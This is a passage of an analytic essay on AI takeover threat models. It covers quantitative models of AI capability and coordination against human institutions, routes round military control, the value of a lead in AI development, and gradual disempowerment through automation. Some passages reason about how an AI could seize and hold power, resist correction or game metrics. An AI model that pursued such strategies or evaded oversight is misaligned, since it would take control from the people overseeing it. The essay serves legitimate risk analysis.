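Suppose the AI has capability 3 and coordination 0.5, which gives it a strength of 1.5, and the institutions have capability 1 and coordination 0.6, which gives them a strength of 0.6. The AI is less coordinated, but it wins 71% of the time if m is 1 and 94% if m is 3. The other rows show what happens if AI tools make the institutions more capable.

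| Institutions' capability | AI's chance if m = 1 | AI's chance if m = 3 | Coordination the AI needs for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 94% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 56% | 66% | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 45% | 37% | 0.6 |

The AI has an even chance in the top row with a third of its opponents' coordination, but in the bottom row it needs as much as they have. How much coherence a takeover needs therefore depends on how good the other side's tools are. This is also why Barak and Edelman put their hopes in people with AI assistants. Grace makes the same comparison with art, where an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than one in late 2022 who had an image generator.

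The model assumes that the AI wants to compete. It also assumes that extra capability can always replace coordination, but more capability may not keep a plot secret when a single informer may be enough to expose it. Finally, it fixes the institutions' coordination at 0.6, although an open attack might unite people who normally disagree, and a clever disinformation campaign might divide them further.

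The biggest omission is what each side owns at the start. Steckler (2026), a former company commander in the US military, was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, he says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid. People operate this equipment, guard it and mostly don't connect it to the internet. Armies also change slowly; the US nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

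Steckler sees three ways round this. AI could take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. He thinks an AI could overcome any one of the obstacles but probably not all of them. That reasoning is sound for any single route, but the AI needs only one of them, and if it were better at strategy than its opponents, it would choose the one they had defended worst. The last route may be the most worrying, because it doesn't require the AI to control any weapons.

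### Why corporations haven't taken over

Grace tested the case for AI risk by rewriting it with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Companies pursue goals because doing so makes money. Those goals differ from ours, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right ones. A large company can also do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, companies should have taken control of the future long ago. They do seek power and cause real problems, but people mostly keep them in check.

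She offers three possible explanations: companies consist of people, who can rein them in; they aren't smart enough; or they aren't coherent enough. She argues that the case for AI risk has to include whichever explanation is right and show that AI is different in that respect.

The best reply concerns the people. A company that wants to break the law on a large scale depends on staff who might refuse. An AI workforce loyal only to its leaders, the danger that *AI-enabled coups* describes, would remove this brake. (The East India Company, which did conquer a subcontinent, had an army that followed its orders.)

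Companies are also slow, because they make decisions in meetings and need months to recruit and train someone. Developers can start another copy of a trained model as soon as they have a computer to run it on. MIRI adds that once computers can do a task at all, they generally come to do it far better and faster than people, and at a far greater scale. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

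Grace had anticipated part of this. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it, so we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any human to out-invent a whole society. She thinks it matters more how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own ends. AI systems that together had slightly more ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could.

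So copying is the strongest reply, and it makes the argument depend on coherence again, because a million copies make a formidable company only if they work towards the same end. Human organisations tend to get worse at this as they grow. Another participant in the hot mess debate remarked that Google is more capable but less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees. Copies of one model might avoid some of that, since they share their training and can exchange notes instantly, but nobody has yet shown that they would keep to one aim of their own across a million different jobs.

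Grace's comparison refutes the short version of the argument, that any superhuman system with the wrong goals ends up in charge, but it is much less reassuring about a system that needs no human staff.

### How much a lead is worth

Human institutions might be outmatched because one project gets too far ahead. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that whether this happens depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project with a six-month lead would finish a three-month takeoff before its nearest rival started one, but if takeoff lasted ten years, the two projects' takeoffs would overlap almost entirely.

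In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a slow, or "soft", takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He imagined something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, he thought, a country 30 years ahead of the rest could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead would be about four months to three years, and technology projects often have leads of that size. The leader could also keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's.

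He later found a serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret discoveries and its rivals make 10 a year, which puts the rivals three years behind. If the rivals speed up to 100 a year, they can match those 30 in less than four months. The leader would then need 300 secret discoveries to stay three years ahead.

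Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a wind behind both cars. If most of the acceleration comes from that wind, the gap in seconds shrinks.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead of a few months could become much more important. The top AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If AI enormously accelerates AI research inside each company, the same few months will separate much more powerful systems from much weaker ones, and the leader's AI may be the only thing able to defend anyone against the leader's AI. Whether the lead is enough depends on how much of the progress the leader makes by itself, and Kokotajlo guessed that 30% of the strategically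 relevant research would probably be enough. Cotra proposes narrowing the gap by requiring companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally.

As Kokotajlo says, an actor with a decisive advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and didn't set out to rule the world, although historians can argue about whether it could have. A company would also have to keep its own government from stopping it. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers. Routes involving the head of an AI company account for only about 8 of those 23 percentage points, mainly because a government can see a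 company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These figures are gut estimates combined in a simple model.

A lead can also run out before its holder decides how to use it. If the lead lasts four months and a board needs six months to agree on a plan, the board never uses it. An AI workforce that could decide in a day would have an advantage over the board, even if its aims were no steadier than the board's.

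### Normal technology or takeover within a year

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that capability turns into power so readily. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a separate species. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies the link between capability and power as the central dispute. People who fear superintelligence assume that a more capable model is more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power it gets. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic and social change to be slow and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They also call superintelligence, as people usually conceive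 of it, "incoherent", meaning that the concept is confused, not that such a system would be inconsistent.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says their framework is correct unless and until a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Christiano's forecast starts from that possibility. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario, in which a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of superhumanly capable copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government.

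Christiano gave one estimate in his first Toronto lecture, which Wells reports, and the others in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Each has its own conditions:

| What happens | By when | On what condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Within a year | None stated | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| AI takeover | Within a year | Developers go full speed, without precautions that would significantly slow them | Significantly more than 10% |
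| Superintelligence | Within a year | Development stays on its current path and doesn't slow | Maybe 1 in 3 |
| AI takeover | Within three years | Development continues as rapidly as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |

These conditions are easy to overlook. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can, but gives no time limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI Foundation, on whose board he sits. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. If they stopped and no takeover followed, that wouldn't count against the higher figures.

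Part of the disagreement is about whether the discontinuity will happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave over a 50% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance. They agreed that even a 20% chance justifies a serious plan.

The remaining question is how fast such AI could gain power. The early steps of Christiano's scenario take place inside computers, where AI has its largest advantage and recent incidents suggest how the trouble might begin. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, discuss several of these, including an attempt by OpenAI agents to upload malicious software to a code repository, and look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Overthrowing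 a government is different because the soldiers and most of the weapons are still outside the AI's reach. A year is very little time for armies to hand over control, so a takeover that soon would probably have to work through their commanders.

### Winning once, winning quickly and staying in power

To win a single contest, an AI needs to keep to its aim only until the contest ends, and a large enough advantage in capability makes up for poor coordination. With the numbers above, 0.2 is enough for even odds. But the win counts as a takeover only if people don't soon reverse it.

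Winning quickly requires less persistence but more agreement across copies. Suppose a plan would take one copy 48 months, and the work can be split perfectly among copies. 48 copies working on it would finish in a month. If only 12 of them take part, they need four months, which might be their whole lead, and the other 36 have that long to report them. A fast attempt also leaves little time to correct mistakes.

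Staying in power looks harder than taking it, because the AI has to keep winning. If it faces a new challenge every year and has a 94% chance of winning each one, its chance of surviving ten years is about 54%. But an AI that won would presumably disarm the institutions it defeated. If that cut their capability from 1 to 0.2, the AI's chance of surviving all ten challenges would rise to over 99%, and its coordination could fall to 0.04 before the odds were even. So an AI could need less coherence to hold power over people than to win it.

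Other AI systems might be more dangerous rivals than human institutions. Cotra suggests that the systems running the American and Chinese militaries could cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. They would have to keep cooperating until people could no longer intervene. If they then fought each other, neither might ever gain a decisive strategic advantage, but their war wouldn't return control to people.

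## Loss of human control without any system that seeks it

People could also lose control without any AI seeking power. If companies, ministries and households each hand more work to AI because it is cheaper or better, people may eventually decide very little themselves. This argument doesn't assume that AI systems have far-reaching goals, so evidence that they are inconsistent or short-sighted weakens it much less than it weakens arguments that do.

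### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people to run them. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote and shop. The systems' dependence on human work also gives people influence, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

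Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fill the army and staff the offices. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped to spread schooling and political rights, even under autocratic governments such as those that once ruled South Korea and Taiwan. Suppose a country gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and every £1 billion it spends on schools brings in £1.5 billion in later taxes. Even a cynical finance minister will fund the schools. The country could then stop depending on its citizens in five steps:

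1. Companies replace their staff with cheaper AI. Taxes on wages shrink to 20% of revenue, and taxes on the profits of automated companies make up the difference.
2. The same £1 billion for schools now brings in less than £0.4 billion. Schools need a minister who cares about children, while data centres pay for themselves.
3. Rival countries automate their armies, so this one does too, and then it automates the police. Nobody is left who might refuse to fire on a crowd.
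4. AI drafts the laws, explains them to ministers and applies them. Parliament still votes, but its members can't tell what a bill does without asking an AI.
5. Voters elect a party that promises to reverse all this. Its ministers discover that revenue, defence and administration depend on the systems they promised to remove, and that neighbouring countries are keeping theirs.

In this scenario, every AI system does the job it was given. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

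### Improving what is easy to measure

The first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a different way to lose control. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, but badly for goals that are harder to measure, such as preventing crime. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap.

Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them. A youth programme would prevent 100 crimes, cutting reports from 600 to 540. A longer reporting form would lower the reporting rate to 50%, cutting reports to 500. A system graded on reported crime will choose the longer form. It doesn't need to plan beyond this year's figures or want to deceive the town.

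At first, people can fix such problems. The town could survey residents about crimes they didn't report, at least until the system finds ways to make residents feel safer than they are. Christiano thinks that as society grows more complex, repairing the measures will become too hard for human reasoning. He expects people to hand that job to trial and error too, again judged by something easy to measure. Countries that slow down will fall behind. Meanwhile, many people really will get richer, so thoughtful observers will disagree about whether anything is wrong.

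Research on older kinds of automation makes this loss of oversight plausible. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) cites findings that people who only supervise a machine detect its errors more slowly than people who do the work themselves, and get less practice at taking over. It also lists a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found patterns of users' autonomy being undermined in conversations with Claude. These findings are about individuals, though, and a government can pay people to stay in practice, as airlines do with pilots.

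### Production that runs on whoever is available

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) examines processes that continue no matter which agents carry out the steps. He compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

In Critch's main story, companies adopt AI software that does managers' work, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. People get cheap goods and generous redundancy payments, so nobody can show a court that the firms have done any harm. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too well defended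 and too necessary to shut down. The firms gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch also tells two versions that end the same way, one in which AI replaces engineers before managers and another in which some banks automate and keep up with the firms.

In these scenarios, competition reduces human control without any person or AI planning it. Suppose half of an economy consists of companies that let AI make every decision and grow by 50% a year, and the other half consists of companies that keep people in charge and grow by 10%. After ten years, the second group's share has fallen to about 4%, even though its companies have grown to more than two and a half times their original size.

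The usual remedies, making a single company's AI safer or shutting that company down, may only send its customers to a competitor. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who contributed to the idea, suggests examining the structure of the whole market, including monopolies, unions and regulation, instead of particular firms.

| Account | What each AI system has to do | What takes the place of a long-term plan |
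|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Do a job better or more cheaply than people, as instructed | Competition between companies and between states |
| *What failure looks like*, first half | Score well on what people measure | Repeated selection of whatever scores best |
| Critch | Help its company to produce and trade faster | Pressure on companies to match the fastest producer |

None of these systems needs a goal that lasts beyond its task. Copies don't need to share a goal, because similar incentives push them all in the same direction.

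*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats gradual loss of control as unintentional, spread over many agents and without a single defining event. Its flowchart leads from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't afford to survive. The last step is a weak point, because people who lose their wages become poor only if they don't own the machines and nobody taxes the owners on their behalf.

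### Votes, property and time

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, develops this objection. People who no longer earn wages can still own shares, and if AI systems own nothing, all the profits go to human owners. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. Ownership might be extremely unequal, but that would concentrate power among a few people instead of taking it from everyone. (Oil states fit this description, since the power their citizens lack belongs to human rulers.)

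Davidson also asks how the leaders of the main governments and AI companies would lose power. There are only a few dozen of them, and if AI is well aligned, they can ask it where events are heading and agree to change course. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

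Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that property, taxes and benefits are only as secure as the state that enforces them, so the proposed remedies rely more on the state just as it stops needing its citizens. He also doubts that people with formal power will keep real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government uses it. In Kulveit's view, the person at the top of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. Government AI might therefore be loyal to the institution without being loyal to any person.

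David Duvenaud, another co-author of the paper, made a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth.

These comparisons give Kulveit and Duvenaud less support than they seem to. Aristocrats and kings lost power to other people, many of whom wanted it. A commenter on Davidson's essay also pointed out that English kings lost power partly through violence. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others, which is close to the traditional account of AI takeover. The reply about property is stronger because it doesn't depend on a historical parallel.

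Slow change should also leave people time to react. Davidson thinks we will understand the problem much better once it begins, and will have advanced AI to help with it, so most of the work can wait. But the early signs could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People would feel better off for part of the time they were losing bargaining power.

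Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. In that scenario, people who profit from AI come to believe that handing control to it is harmless. Companies sell them AI that affirms this belief, and those who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though he still doubts that culture would change so much.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, when societies also notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but people might not win, since a government that fears unrest has one more reason to automate its police.

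### Does the process need AI that resists?

Wide use of AI systems and their local obedience don't fully explain why people couldn't reverse a gradual loss of control. In Critch's story, the facilities are well defended. If their owners order them to close and the defences stay up, some system is resisting correction. An automated chief executive that served its shareholders would presumably warn the board. The board might have told it to stop checking in because the meetings made the company slower than its rivals. That would explain why the board didn't know, but not why the company would disobey once the board found out.

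Christiano's version also includes some resistance. He writes in *What failure looks like* that millions of systems pursuing simple goals would end up opposing large attempts at reform. In a 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP, he said that people eventually couldn't undo the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including AI, wouldn't want them to. This opposition goes beyond obedience, but it wouldn't require a shared plan or a lasting desire for power. The system graded on reported crime might treat a reformer as another obstacle to a good score.

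Humans might lose control through dependence alone, even if no system resists them. The ministers in the fifth step have the legal authority to switch everything off, and every system would obey. They don't do it because the country would have no revenue, no army and perhaps no food deliveries. How long they stay dependent is determined by how quickly they could train people and rebuild the old institutions. A country that kept a reserve of trained staff might manage this in a few years if its rivals left it alone.

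The halfway stage may also be short. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that it is unstable, because people will either use fairly well-aligned AI to improve alignment and undo the damage or, if they have lost the power to do that, soon lose nearly all control. Davidson makes much the same argument. Christiano replied to Shulman that the period in which people can't steer society but no robot army has yet attacked might last only about a year. He sees the gradual loss of control as the last chance to prevent a more violent loss, and the later stage does involve systems that seek influence.

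### Takeover, seizure and accident

Critch's story ends in an AI takeover, because the automated firms decide what happens and people can no longer stop them. A rich society that has lost influence but could still switch the systems off has not undergone a takeover, and neither has a world run by fifty shareholders. The ministers who could switch off their systems only by starving the country are a borderline case, though most people would probably say they had lost control.

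Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates the question of whether AI systems gain power from the question of whether humans lose it. Humans could lose power without AI systems gaining it, because people might lose influence to markets and bureaucracies that no AI system directs. This outcome also does not fit neatly with Christiano's definition of takeover, because each system has at most a local goal.

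Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual loss of control gives no new reason to expect a sudden AI seizure of power in the near future. Companies need time to win customers, governments need time to change laws, and at nearly every step somebody with authority agrees to the change. In a sudden seizure, AI systems would have to act against the people who hold authority before those people had handed it over. That would require motives and coordination that the gradual argument does not depend on.

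However, a long handover could make a later seizure of power easier. Christiano thinks the most likely takeovers would happen in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. A system that sought power would face less opposition in such a world.

Erratic AI can cause a disaster without transferring power to anyone. In another of Critch's stories, two hostile countries each build an AI system that detects attacks and retaliates automatically. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone, so no AI rules afterwards. The result is the same if human officers make the final decision but believe the false alarm. The industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect from inconsistent models would not put anyone new in charge either.

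Accidents and harmful processes can have a common cause. Critch points out that the malfunction leads to war only because both countries deter threats with threats. More reliable detectors and less distrust would both help.

We can tell an accident from a takeover by who makes the decisions once the immediate damage is over. If a faulty system wrecks a power grid, engineers repair the grid and people decide whether to use AI in it again. The chain of automated failures that Christiano fears would look much like an ordinary accident at first, but powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

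Inconsistent errors make accidents more likely, but they also slow a gradual handover of control to AI, because a government is unlikely to let software run its tax office if the software keeps losing records. That obstacle disappears as AI becomes more reliable, even if the systems still have no lasting aims.
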